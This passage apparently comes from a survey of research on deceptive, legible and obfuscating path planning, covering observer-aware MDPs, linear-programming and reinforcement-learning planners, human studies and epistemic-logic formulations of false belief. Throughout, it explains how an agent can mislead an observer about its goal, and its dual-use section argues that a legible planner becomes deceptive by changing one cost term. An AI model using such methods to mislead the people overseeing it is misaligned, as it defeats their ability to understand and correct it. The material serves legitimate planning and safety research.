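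Their observer is naive, which they consider reasonable for a first or only encounter. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers observers who can learn over repeated encounters, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Planning for magnitude within a budget

A planner that only pushes back the last deceptive point does not favor column 5 over the middle of the grid. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, also object that the original strategies use only one false goal and can't account for how far the agent can travel. Their planner assigns a magnitude to every position and looks for the path with the highest total within a distance budget. With simulation as the magnitude, it would select the three deceptive routes in the earlier table,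 in that order, for budgets of 12, 14 and 20 steps on the two-goal grid.

Maximising the total can cause problems because it grows with the length of the path. In a trial on an 11-by-11 grid, the version that maximised dissimulation began by circling, probably to use up its budget where the magnitude was high, and was no longer deceptive in the last two fifths of its path. It also took much longer to compute than any of the original four strategies, and the computation time grew exponentially with the size of the map. For large maps, Xu and colleagues therefore plan on a shrunken copy, take the turning points from the result and connect them on the full map with a fast ordinary path planner. This is faster but less deceptive.

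### Uncertain outcomes and human observers

Robot arms and vehicles in traffic don't move from cell to cell with certainty. In 2014 and 2015, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied three strategies for deceptive arm motion: exaggerating toward a false goal, switching between the false and the real goal, and staying ambiguous. They found exaggeration more deceptive than ambiguity. Their method for exaggerating adjusts a path the way Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility method does, but raises the probability an observer assigns to the false goal. It can therefore also get stuck on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall.

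Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, avoid this problem and also allow for actions with uncertain outcomes. Their observer expects the agent to keep its costs low but to behave somewhat randomly, and his belief again depends only on the start and the current position. For exaggeration, each step has a deception cost of

1 + P(real goal) − P(likeliest false goal)

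which is close to 0 when the observer is sure of the false goal and close to 2 when he is sure of the real one. For ambiguity, the cost adds up the differences in probability between all pairs of goals.

With the observer of the two-goal grid, the exaggeration costs add up to 19.4 for the left-first route, 13.3 for the route up the middle and 13.1 for the route up column 5. A 20-step route that turns back just short of B totals only 11.9. Every extra step counts, but steps near B add so little that this planner would accept a longer detour. Pacing up and down would only increase the total.

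Savas and colleagues find the best behaviour with linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The constraints require the agent to leave every state as often as it enters it and to reach its real goal with the highest possible probability. Any local optimum of a linear program is also a global one, so the solution is optimal for that observer model. A second program then picks the behaviour with the fewest steps among those with the same deception cost. Without it, the agent could linger wherever the observer is certain of the false goal, because the deception cost there is zero.

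The method can also include a deadline. In an example on Manhattan's road network with realistic travel times, the agent had to arrive on time with a probability of 0.8. With a deadline of 30 minutes, it took a shortest route, and with 40 minutes, it went toward the false goal first. The agent also took a shortest route when the observer expected very inefficient behaviour, because such an observer learns almost nothing from the path and the agent cannot use it to mislead them.

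Savas and colleagues then tested exaggerated paths on people. In one study, 320 participants each saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of a single path on a small grid with obstacles and guessed which of two goals the agent was heading for. Their method caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa's method. Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy, going through the false goal, also deceived people significantly more often than those two (p < 0.001).

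The other study had four possible goals and 240 participants. Going through a false goal worked badly because the false goal nearest the real one lay on the way to it, so the path was just the shortest one. The new method did significantly better than this strategy. It didn't significantly outperform the arm-motion method on participants' first guesses, but it did when they could also name a second choice (p < 0.001). This suggests that the new method led people to dismiss the real goal, while the arm-motion method only made it their second guess.

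These studies give better evidence of deception than tests on programs, but each used one map that suited its hypothesis. They also left out the more serious competitor, the strategy of removing truthful positions. The printed statistics for the larger study fit a design with three methods and 240 people, not the four methods and 320 people described, so its exact test values are doubtful.

### Deception without a map

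Someone who stacks blocks or ships parcels can also work toward a false goal, but there may be no obvious halfway point between two goals. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023) look for other intermediate states that a planner can find in any domain.

A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the only door to a room is locked, having its key is a landmark for getting in. The agent can first achieve the false goal that shares the most landmarks with its real goal, then pursue the real one. Or it can achieve only the shared landmarks first and leave those that only the real goal needs until last. In a puzzle with keys and padlocks, the shortest plan takes 24 actions, the first strategy takes 48, and the second takes 30.

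A plan can also stop at a state in the middle of the goals. A centroid has the lowest average distance to them, and a minimum covering state has the lowest maximum distance. On the two-goal grid, the minimum covering state is (4,8), so a plan that stops there takes the route up the middle. Price and colleagues also calculate such states without the real goal, so that stopping there draws the observer's attention away from it.

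They tested twelve strategies on ten problems in each of three domains, with three possible goals per problem. The table shows the average plan cost and, in brackets, how much of the plan passed without a goal-recognition program ranking the real goal first.

| Plan | Grid with keys | Blocks | Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 6.8 (72%) | 8.0 (54%) | 13.7 (44%) |
| Through the closest false goal | 14.0 (92%) | 17.7 (87%) | 21.3 (90%) |
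| Through the false goal with the most similar landmarks | 15.6 (88%) | 21.9 (89%) | 22.3 (90%) |
| Through a minimum covering state | 8.2 (85%) | 12.0 (65%) | 16.0 (69%) |

The covering state in the last row lies between the real goal and the goal closest to the start. Going through a false goal deceived the program most but made the plan far longer than the shortest one. Going through the covering state gave a good part of the deception with less added length, especially on the grid. But finding the covering state was slow. In logistics, it took 66 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for the plan based on similar landmarks.

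Price and colleagues disagree with Masters and Sardina about what counts as deception. They argue that an observer who correctly believes that the real goal is one of several has not been misled. They call an action truthful if it begins an optimal plan for the real goal from the agent's current state, and deceptive otherwise. By this definition, the route up the middle of the grid contains no deception.

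This has some merit, since an undecided observer holds no false belief. But the definition gives an odd result for column 5. The observer favours B for nine steps, yet only the first step to the right counts as deceptive, because every later step is on a shortest route to A from the agent's current position.

Their overall score divides the share of actions that are deceptive by the share of the plan's cost beyond that of the shortest plan. On the two-goal grid, each deceptive step adds exactly two steps to the route, one away and one back. Column 5 therefore scores (1/14) / (2/14) = 0.5, and going through B scores (4/20) / (8/20) = 0.5. A detour of any other length would get the same score. The results for the grid with keys fit this pattern, since three quite different strategies shared the highest average, which was also 0.50. The recognition results are therefore more useful for comparing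 strategies in such domains.

### Learning to deceive on unfamiliar maps

The planners described so far need a complete description of the world and have to start again whenever it changes. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, 2024) describes how to train an agent to deceive on maps it has never encountered. Each map is represented as a graph of connected positions. The agent uses a graph neural network, which can work on graphs of any size because it computes its output from each position's surroundings. The agent receives as input only the positions within a few steps, its distances to the real goal and the false goal, and the time it has left.

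During training, the agent receives a bonus for deception the first time it visits each position. Giving the bonus only once per position discourages walking in circles. The agent also receives a reward of 1 for reaching the real goal. If it runs out of time, it receives a penalty of 1 and loses all its bonuses.

For exaggeration, the bonus is the simulation magnitude. The usual measure of ambiguity gave too weak a signal far from the goals, so Fatemi and colleagues replaced it with

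1 − |d(n, B) − d(n, A)| / d(A, B)

On the two-goal grid, the bonus is 1 in column 4, 0.75 in column 5 and 0 in column 0. It agrees with the observer's uncertainty on this grid because both goals are equally far from the start. If the agent started at (2,0) instead, the observer would stay undecided as long as the agent walked up column 2, but the bonus would still be highest in column 4. The agent would then learn to stay between the goals, which doesn't always keep the observer undecided.

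Fatemi and colleagues trained the agent on six grids of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 cells. Without further training, it found deceptive paths on new and larger grids and through a simulated forest, where it moved along lines halfway between neighbouring trees. The time limit controls how much it deceives. With no extra steps, it takes a shortest path, and with 30, 60 or 90, it makes increasingly wide detours toward the false goal. A user can change the limit while the agent is on its way. The agent can also switch to another false goal, which sometimes produces an S-shaped path.

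This flexibility is the method's main advantage over linear programming, which guarantees the best behaviour only on the map it has solved. But the evidence for it is mostly illustrative. On the new grids, Fatemi and colleagues chose starts and goals that they expected to show the agent at its best. They trained it with only one false goal and did not test whether its paths deceive people.

### When the observer can intervene

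The assassin in the convoy example matters because of what he does after he gets his orders. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) includes such actions in the planning problem. The observer can change the map once, for example by blocking a passage. He calculates how much each intervention would cost an agent with each possible goal, weights these costs by how likely he thinks each goal is, and chooses the intervention with the highest expected cost.

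Suppose the observer of the two-goal grid can put up one barrier after the agent's sixth step, adding ten steps to the trip to either A or B. He obstructs whichever goal he thinks is more likely, and tosses a coin if he thinks they are equally likely.

| Route | P(A) after six steps | Expected extra steps | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, then up | 0.88 | 10 | 22 |
| Up the middle, then left | 0.50 | 5 | 17 |
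| Up column 5, then left | 0.38 | 0 | 14 |
| Through B | 0.12 | 0 | 20 |

Column 5 is the best route because the agent only has to change the observer's decision. Making him surer of B would take six more steps without affecting that decision. If a barrier added only two steps instead of ten, the route up the middle would be best, with an expected total of 13. If the observer could only obstruct A, he would do so whatever he believed, so deception would be pointless.

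Suttle and colleagues let the agent minimise either of two costs. The first is the cost the observer expects to impose. Minimising it keeps the observer unsure where an intervention would hurt most, which corresponds to ambiguity. The second is the cost of the intervention the observer will actually choose, given the agent's real goal. Minimising this cost corresponds to exaggeration. Either can replace the original deception cost in the linear program of Savas and colleagues.

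They compared these objectives with the original ones and with a cautious planner that prepares for the worst possible intervention. On one of their two test grids, the observer could affect the cost of reaching only some of the goals. The original exaggeration method still made detours toward the other goals, which lengthened the path without influencing the observer's choice.

The new objectives did best when the observer intervened during what Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window, when his belief still depends strongly on the agent's movements and an intervention can still greatly lengthen its journey. The window was steps 1 to 5 on one grid and steps 19 to 30 on the other. Within it, the new objectives led to shorter journeys than the original exaggeration method and did about as well as the cautious planner or better. But on the second grid the original ambiguity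 method did better than them after step 26, and outside the windows the results were mixed. An agent that can't tell when the observer will act may therefore gain little over the cautious planner, which needs no model of the observer's beliefs.

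## One planning problem for revealing and concealing

Most of the planners described so far do the same two things. They keep track of the agent's state and of what the observer would believe at that point, and they look for a plan that keeps both kinds of cost low:

Σ [c(s_t, a_t) + w · K(b_t)]

Here c is the cost of taking action a_t in state s_t, b_t is the observer's belief after that step, K is the cost the agent attaches to that belief, and w is the weight given to K. Some planners give early beliefs more weight or count only the last one. The choice of K determines whether the plan is open or deceptive.

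The table shows K for each kind of plan. Its formulas come from Sreedharan and colleagues and from Miura and Zilberstein's *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021), but are rewritten here so that a lower K is always better. g* is the true goal, g′ is a false one, n is the number of candidate goals, and H is the entropy of the observer's belief.

| Plan | Belief cost K | Belief the agent wants |
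| --- | --- | --- |
| Legible | 1 − P(g*) | The goal is g* |
| Explicable | P(unknown model) | This is an agent I understand |
| Predictable | 1 − P(actual rest of the plan) | I know what comes next |
| Obfuscating | log₂ n − H | It could be any of the goals |
| Deceptive, hiding the true goal | P(g*) | The goal is something other than g* |
| Deceptive, showing a false goal | 1 − P(g′) | The goal is g′ |

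A legible plan and a plan that shows a false goal use the same formula with different targets. Hiding the true goal reverses the sign of the P(g*) term. With only two candidate goals, hiding the true goal and showing the false one have identical cost functions, because making the true goal seem less likely makes the false one seem more likely.

An agent that minimised the entropy of the observer's beliefs about its goal might make the observer sure of the wrong goal, so legibility and obfuscation are not simply opposites. Explicable and predictable plans concern questions other than the goal.

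We can compare the familiar routes on the two-goal grid under three of these costs, with A as the true goal, β = 0.25 and w = 1. Each total is the number of steps plus the sum of the belief costs after each step.

| Route | Steps | Legible | Obfuscating | Hiding A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, then up | 12 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 22.1 |
| Up the middle, then left | 12 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Up column 5, then left | 14 | 21.1 | 15.4 | 20.9 |
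| Through B | 20 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

Given the same map and observer, the same program produces the left-first route in one case and the middle route in the others.

Reversing the sign needs some care. The legible cost is 1 − P(A), so its exact negative is P(A) − 1, while the table uses P(A). The two differ by 1 per step, which doesn't affect the ranking of plans of equal length. But P(A) − 1 can reward an agent for taking extra steps. If w were 1.2, each step an agent took pacing up and down below B would add 1 to its total cost and subtract 1.2 × 0.88 = 1.06, so the agent would never go to A.

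### Observer-aware Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a standard model for planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware version keeps the states, actions and probabilities and adds three components:

- Θ is a set of types, which are the possible goals, intentions or abilities the observer might ascribe to the agent.
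- B is a function that takes everything the agent has done so far and returns the observer's assumed belief about its type.
- R is a reward that can depend on this belief as well as on the state and the action.

The agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards less. Changing R produces the different kinds of plan in the table.

B can be any function, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly apply Bayes' rule at each step, following Baker and colleagues. The observer expects an agent of type θ to take action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a | θ)), where Q is the Q-function for that type (its expected future reward).

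This observer compares each action with the others available in the same state, so he can learn from actions the agent could have taken but didn't. On the two-goal grid, he gives A a probability of 0.88 after the agent has walked four cells left. As the agent climbs column 0, he sees that it never turns right, which an agent bound for B might well have done. By the time the agent reaches A, his probability for A has risen to 0.97. With the posterior formula used elsewhere, that probability would have stayed at 0.88.

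Types can describe an agent's abilities as well as its goals. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, an observer doubts that a robot can handle an oddly shaped block, so the robot picks the block up and puts it down again. If the reward depends only on this belief, the robot may keep repeating the demonstration. Adding explicability to the reward, with a random agent as an extra type, makes the robot stop sooner. In a maze, the same addition shortens the detour an agent takes to show which goal it isn't heading for.

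Another example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian. The types are a car that has noticed the pedestrian and one that hasn't. The first type acts most legibly by braking at once, long before it needs to.

Predictability fits this framework less well. To represent what the observer expects the agent to do next, the model would need a separate type for every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially.

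Belief rewards also make planning harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action depends only on the current state, but here it also depends on the observer's belief, and so on the history that produced it. Miura and Zilberstein prove that, for an observer who uses Bayes' rule, deciding whether the agent can reach a given total reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but all known methods can take exponential time.

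The proof uses the observer's belief to record the agent's choices. The agent assigns "true" or "false" to a series of variables, and each "false" reduces the probability of one type to zero. The final reward can then depend on whether the assignments satisfy a logical formula, so maximizing it requires solving a satisfiability problem already known to be this hard. The task remains NP-hard even if nothing is random and the agent must always take the same action in the same state.

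PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be easier than the EXPSPACE-complete problem of finding a k-ambiguous plan, but the two results are based on different measures of problem size. Miura and Zilberstein list every state separately and limit the number of steps, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues describe states by combinations of facts, which is far more compact.

Miura and Zilberstein's exact search could not solve some small problems, including the maze with a legible agent, within its limits of an hour and 2 GB of memory. They had more success with UCT, which estimates the value of each action by simulating what might follow. UCT improved on the plan that ignored the observer in every task but one, where that plan was already the best. However, if UCT has to stop early, it guarantees nothing about the quality of its plan.

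*Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two methods with theoretical guarantees. Both replace the continuous range of beliefs with regularly spaced points. If the agent on the two-goal grid considered only P(A) = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it would have 81 × 11 = 891 combinations of position and belief. Grid-VI works through the combinations systematically, while Grid-RTDP concentrates on the promising ones. Grid-RTDP's plans improve with computing time about as well as those of the existing method, which has no guarantees.

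### An observer who sees only part of the route

Miura and Zilberstein assume that the observer sees every state and action. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet drop this assumption in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025). Their observer receives a signal after each action, and the agent knows what that signal is. The agent can therefore still work out what the observer believes and plan over pairs of a state and a belief.

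They also replace the fixed type with a target variable that can change at every step. The target can be a goal that the agent changes along the way, or its next action or position, so modelling predictability no longer requires a type for every path. The problem is still PSPACE-complete with these additions.

Lepers and colleagues tested the method in simulated mazes. In one, the agent had three possible goals and was visible only in a particular row. An agent heading for the left goal avoided the middle of that row, where it would have seemed more likely to be heading for the middle goal. It went to the leftmost visible cell and stepped in and out of view several times before moving on, because each appearance made the observer more certain of the left goal. A person might find this behaviour very strange, but the agent was not penalised for looking strange because this observer model had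 no unknown-model hypothesis.

The explicable agent went straight through the middle cell, which was consistent with all three goals. In another maze, where the observer noticed the agent only half the time it was in a visible cell, the legible agent took a longer path through more visible cells.

The table compares the observer-aware plans with plans that only minimise the cost of movement. Values closer to zero are better, but values in different rows aren't comparable.

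| Aim | Observer-aware plan | Cheapest plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legible, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 |
| Legible, observer often misses the agent | −3.02 | −3.26 |
| Explicable | −1.05 | −1.51 |
| Predictable next action | −1.61 | −3.41 |
| Predictable next position | −2.46 | −8.40 |

The gains are largest for predictability. But the tests use the same observer model that the agent planned for, so the table shows that the optimisation works but not whether people would understand the agent better.

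A plan can score well on some belief costs even if it never reaches the goal and leaves the observer with a false belief. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent only for the predictability of its next action, it never reached its goal. It stayed in a place where the observer kept correctly predicting that it would choose "down", although the observer was wrong about where the agent was. Adding a cost for movement solved the problem.

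### The argument for dual use

The common form suggests that research on helpful, legible agents also helps people build deceptive ones. The argument has three premises:

1. To plan for an observer's belief, an agent only needs a predictor of what he would believe after any given behaviour.
2. The predictor is the same whichever belief the agent wants him to have.
3. The observer can't tell from the behaviour whether it is leading him to a true belief.

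If all three are true, anyone with a legible planner can make it deceptive by changing K, and the observer won't notice. Sreedharan and colleagues make the core of this argument when they point out that a plan counts as legible only if the observer's conclusion is true, which the observer can't check.

The planners in the first table need only a model of the task and a predictor of the observer's beliefs, but the predictor has to predict the relevant belief. A program that estimates which goal the observer has in mind may not predict which route he expects. The agent may also need to know what the observer will do with his belief. In the earlier barrier example, making him surer of B wasted steps once he had decided to obstruct B.

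If the observer is naive, the predictor stays the same whatever the agent wants, because he draws the same conclusion from the same route. Miura and Zilberstein give an example of an observer who is not naive. An agent approaches Y to make him believe that Y is its goal, but he suspects manipulation and concludes that the goal is X.

Even his conclusion depends on what he thinks the agent wants, not on what it really wants. But friends and enemies tend to think differently about an agent's motives, so a predictor based on people who trust the agent may fail with people who don't. A legible planner is therefore less useful to a deceiver than the argument suggests.

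On the grid, an agent that wants A and plans to be legible goes four steps left and eight steps up. An agent that wants B but plans to show A can take the same 12 steps, and the observer then can't tell the two apart from those steps by any method of inference. Their behaviour differs only afterwards, when the honest agent stops and the other one turns right. The observer could do better if he knew something else about the agents, such as how often each kind comes through the hall.

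The argument is therefore sound for a single encounter with a naive observer, at least until the agent reaches its goal. But a false belief can take more steps to produce than a true one, and it may not last as long. When the agent's goal is A and it wants the observer to believe this, the same steps serve both aims, so producing the true belief takes no extra steps. To make the observer equally sure that the goal is B, the agent must take the longer route through B, and an observer who sees every step will favour A again before the agent gets there.

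Just hiding the goal can take about as little effort as showing it, both on the grid and in Kulkarni and colleagues' earlier tests. The goal can also stay hidden after the agent reaches it, if the observer can't see the agent arrive.

Observers also react differently when they discover what the agent is trying to do. They have little reason to resist an agent that is trying to be legible, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that they may even tolerate inefficient behaviour because they see it as an attempt to communicate. If they find out that the agent is trying to deceive them, they will stop taking its movements at face value.

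Explicability is neither clearly revealing nor clearly concealing, because its definition doesn't require the observer's belief to be true. An agent usually has to plan for explicability when its real model isn't among those the observer considers. By behaving as the observer expects, the agent confirms a wrong model. Sreedharan and colleagues note that such plans score as highly deceptive under their own formula, but say they could be called white lies, since they are only meant to make the interaction easier.

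The agent tells a white lie of this kind when it walks through the water on the grid because the observer expects a dry floor. To keep up that impression, it accepts a plan that is one step worse than its best one. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which the agent chooses, from the plans that are optimal for itself, the one that best matches the observer's expectations. If a wet cell cost 2 instead of 4, walking straight through would be the agent's best plan anyway. The observer would still think the floor was dry, but the agent would only be lying by omission.

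### One plan for a friend and an enemy

An agent may want the same plan to inform one observer and conceal information from another. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a truck that has to deliver two of four packages. Two are at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. A friend can tell which factory each package comes from, but an enemy can't tell the packages apart.

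If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which packages they are, while the enemy is left with six possible pairs.

Kulkarni and colleagues measure this advantage with the goal difference:

(goals possible for the enemy − goals possible for the friend) / (n − 1)

It is (6 − 1) / 5 = 1 for the second plan, the highest possible value, and (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4 for the first.

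On the two-goal grid, suppose the friend sees only the agent's column and the enemy only its row. As before, the column rules out B when the agent reaches A, but the row doesn't. The goal difference is 1 whichever route the agent takes, so it is due entirely to the observers' different sensors.

The route matters if the enemy instead sees the exact cell in rows 0 to 6 and nothing above row 6. Both observers then learn the goal if the route goes left first, so the goal difference is 0. If it goes up the middle, only the friend learns the goal, so the difference is 1. If the friend and the enemy had the same sensor and the same initial knowledge, no route could give one an advantage over the other.

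Kulkarni and colleagues compute such plans in two ways. The first uses an integer program, which optimises a formula over yes-or-no variables, to find the highest goal difference for a given number of steps. The second extends the set-based search for obfuscating plans by tracking each observer's beliefs separately. It looks for a plan that leaves the enemy with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j.

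They conclude that, if all goals were equally likely at first, the enemy can identify the goal with probability at most 1/k and the friend with probability at least 1/j. These bounds also require the signals to leave the remaining goals equally likely.

In three small domains, including an 8-by-8 grid, the integer program achieved a higher goal difference than the search, but it was slower and its plans were longer. It could not handle the three larger domains. There, with five goals per problem and k = j = 3, the search achieved average goal differences of 0.26 in Blocksworld, 0.24 in Logistics and 0.36 in Driverlog. The enemy therefore had only about one more possible goal to consider than the friend, or one and a half in Driverlog. Planning for only one observer gave worse results and sometimes left the enemy better informed than the friend.

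Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, study a similar problem for a robot moving through open space. Each observer sees only part of the area and has a motive rated from −1 (enemy) to +1 (friend). The robot's legibility to an observer is Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score for the part of the path that observer can see, and its illegibility is 1 minus that score. The robot looks for the path with the highest total of legibility to friends and illegibility to enemies, each weighted by the strength of the observer's motive.

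A path's legibility depends on whether the observer can see the robot, as well as on the path's shape. In a scene with one friendly observer, the path that would have been most legible to someone who could see everything avoided the observer's field of view and scored 0.333, below the straight path's 0.440. The new planner kept the robot in view for longer and scored 0.452, only slightly better than the straight path.

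The planner can deal with an enemy by moving the robot toward a decoy goal or keeping it out of the enemy's sight. The table shows how legible the robot is to each observer in three scenes, each with one friend and one enemy.

| Scene | Path | Friend | Enemy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views overlap partly | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of the enemy's sight | 0.540 | 0 |
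| Friend (+1) sees only part of what the enemy (−0.25) sees | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Enemy (−1) sees only part of what the friend (+0.25) sees | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the views overlapped only partly, the robot could inform the friend through movements outside the enemy's view. When one view lay inside the other, misleading the enemy also misled the friend, and the two scores fell together. Identical sensors impose the same limit, because the robot can't lead two observers to different beliefs if they see the same movements and reason in the same way.

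In the scene with the stronger friend, the planner also did worse than the straight path by the paper's objective. The straight path scores 0.431 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.442) = 0.57, and the computed path scores 0.54. The planner starts its search from the straight path, so the search lowered the score, possibly because it follows a modified cost instead of the objective.

The zero for staying out of sight is also misleading. Yammanuru and colleagues set the probability of the true goal to 0 if the observer has seen nothing, but a real observer would keep his prior, which is 0.33 with three equally likely goals. The decoy path's 0.294 is lower and would be the better result, so a decoy can leave the observer worse informed than if he had seen nothing. Yammanuru and colleagues warn, however, that he may learn to recognise the trick if the robot repeats it.

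## Stating the observer's inference as nested-belief goals

An agent that plans with a numerical belief cost tries to raise or lower a probability. It can also treat a belief as a condition to achieve, as it would being at A. Epistemic planning takes this approach, with goals that can refer to what agents know or believe as well as to the state of the world. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2021) describes it as planning that takes account of how information passes between agents. The goals can be nested, so an agent can plan for the observer to believe that the agent believes something.

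### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Before the woman moves, the man in the hall considers two worlds possible, one in which she is going to door A and one in which she is going to door B. He believes a statement if it is true in every world he considers possible, so he believes that she is going to one of the doors but has no belief about which.

To represent nested beliefs, we also have to specify, for each world, which worlds each person considers possible there. In each of the two worlds, the woman considers only that world possible, because she knows her goal. The man therefore believes that she knows her goal, although he doesn't know it himself.

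Knowledge works the same way, except that the worlds a person considers possible must always include the actual one. So anything a person knows is true, while a belief can be false.

If the true goal is A, the main kinds of plan aim at these conditions:

| Plan | Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legible | Know_o goal(A) | The observer knows that the goal is A |
| Obfuscating | ¬Know_o goal(A) ∧ ¬Know_o goal(B) | The observer doesn't know which goal it is |
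| Deceptive, showing a false goal | goal(A) ∧ Bel_o goal(B) | The goal is A, but the observer believes it is B |

The letter o stands for the observer, ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". An agent that dissimulates without simulating satisfies the obfuscating condition.

Deception has to be modelled with belief rather than knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood. If the woman is going to A, a man modelled only by what he knows can never rule out that she is going there. A planner limited to knowledge can therefore keep him ignorant of her destination but can't give him a false belief about it. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first version of EFP, another epistemic planner, could not model agents who share false information because it handled only nested knowledge.

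### Crossing out worlds on the grid

To connect these conditions with the agent's movements, we need a rule for which worlds a step removes. Dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how actions change beliefs, represents an action as one or more events. Each event has a precondition, and only the worlds that meet it remain after the event (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022, *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*).

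For an observer who expects the agent to waste no steps, the precondition is that the step begins a cheapest plan for the goal. With d for the cheapest cost as before, a step from n to n′ is compatible with goal g if

d(n, g) = 1 + d(n′, g)

On the two-goal grid, the agent starts 12 steps from both goals.

| First step | Cost to A | Cost to B | Worlds left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, to (3,0) | 11 | 13 | A |
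| Up, to (4,1) | 11 | 11 | A and B |
| Right, to (5,0) | 13 | 11 | B |

This is Ramírez and Geffner's test from 2009, applied one step at a time. A planner also has to specify when a condition must hold. If the observer only has to identify A by the end, any of the 495 shortest routes will do, because each includes a step left. If he has to identify it after the first step, 165 of them qualify. If he must still be undecided after eight steps, only the route straight up the middle qualifies.

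The rule needs an addition for deception. If the agent is really going to A and steps right, the rule removes the actual world, leaving no true goal for the observer to be wrong about. We can solve this with two events. The real event is a step right by an agent with any goal, but the observer takes it for a step right by an agent that wastes no steps. The actual world then remains, with A as the goal, but the only world the observer considers possible is the one where the goal is B, so goal(A) ∧ Bel_o goal(B) is true.

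Singh and colleagues use a similar construction for the children's story *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse scares off a fox by telling it about an imaginary monster. One event represents the announcement as the mouse understands it, and the other represents it as the fox understands it. Afterwards, the fox believes the monster exists, but the mouse doesn't.

An agent that takes a shortest route to its real goal can never give this observer a false belief. Each of its steps begins a shortest plan for that goal, so the observer never rules out the world with the real goal. To mislead him, the agent must take a step that does not begin such a plan. This supports Price and colleagues' definition of a deceptive action. On the route up column 5, the only step that is deceptive in their sense is also the only one that makes the observer rule out A, and the resulting false belief lasts until the agent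 turns left.

It is safer to state the legible condition with belief than with knowledge, as goal(A) ∧ Bel_o goal(A). When the observer sees a step left and concludes that the goal is A, he is assuming that the agent wastes no steps. An agent going to B could have made the same move to mislead him, so his conclusion, though true, hardly amounts to knowledge.

### When no world remains

After going up column 5, the agent turns left at (5,8). No optimal plan for B begins with that step, and the observer ruled out A at the start, so he has no possible worlds left. By the definition of belief, he would now believe every statement, including that the goal is A and that it isn't. The usual logic of belief doesn't allow this, and in the logic Singh and colleagues use, an agent with no possible worlds doesn't exist.

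The observer must therefore revise his beliefs. He could count the wasted steps each goal would require and keep the goals with the fewest. After the first step left, at (4,8), both goals require two, so he would again consider both possible. After another step left, A still requires two but B requires four, so he would believe that the goal is A. With equal priors, this method always ranks the goals in the same order as the posterior formula, but it requires comparing plan lengths, which the logical rule had avoided.

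The observer could also conclude that he has misunderstood the agent, which the unknown-model hypothesis represents numerically. Sreedharan and colleagues model an observer who accepts only optimal plans by letting β grow without limit, and they obtain the unknown model by setting β to zero. If the explicit models allow only optimal plans, a single wasted step leaves the unknown model as the only explanation.

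The table compares this strict observer, before any revision, with the numerical one from the earlier sections (β = 0.25, equal priors).

| Route | What the strict observer believes | What the numerical observer believes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, then up | A from step 1 | P(A) is 0.62 at step 1 and 0.88 from step 4 |
| Up the middle, then left | Undecided up to step 8, then A | P(A) is 0.50 up to step 8 and 0.62 at step 9 |
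| Up column 5, then left | B up to step 9, no world at step 10 | P(B) is 0.62 up to step 9 and 0.50 at step 10 |
| Through B | B up to step 12, no world at step 13 | P(B) is 0.88 at step 12 and 0.82 at step 13 |

The strict observer does better in the last row. He notices that something is wrong as soon as the agent walks past B, which is when Masters and Sardina expect a person to see through the trick. The numerical observer still thinks B is much more likely.

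But he is also certain after a single step, so one careless step by an honest agent can convince him of the wrong goal. A planner that relies on him can't tell a slightly legible route from a very legible one. If the agent goes one step left and then climbs column 3, the observer is as sure of A as if it had gone all the way to column 0. Since people and robots rarely move with perfect efficiency, the numerical observer is usually the better model.

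Unlike the numerical cost of showing a goal, the logical version represents the agent's actual goal and the observer's belief separately. A designer can therefore prohibit deception by requiring goal(g) to be true whenever Bel_o goal(g) is true. On the grid, this would prevent an agent going to A from stepping right but still allow every shortest route. The planner checks this requirement against the belief it predicts, so the prohibition is only as reliable as the observer model.

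### What the observer thinks the agent is doing

Nested beliefs also let us distinguish between informing someone openly and merely letting them find out. If the agent wants to signal its goal openly, the observer has to believe that the goal is A and also that the agent meant to inform him:

Bel_o (goal(A) ∧ informing)

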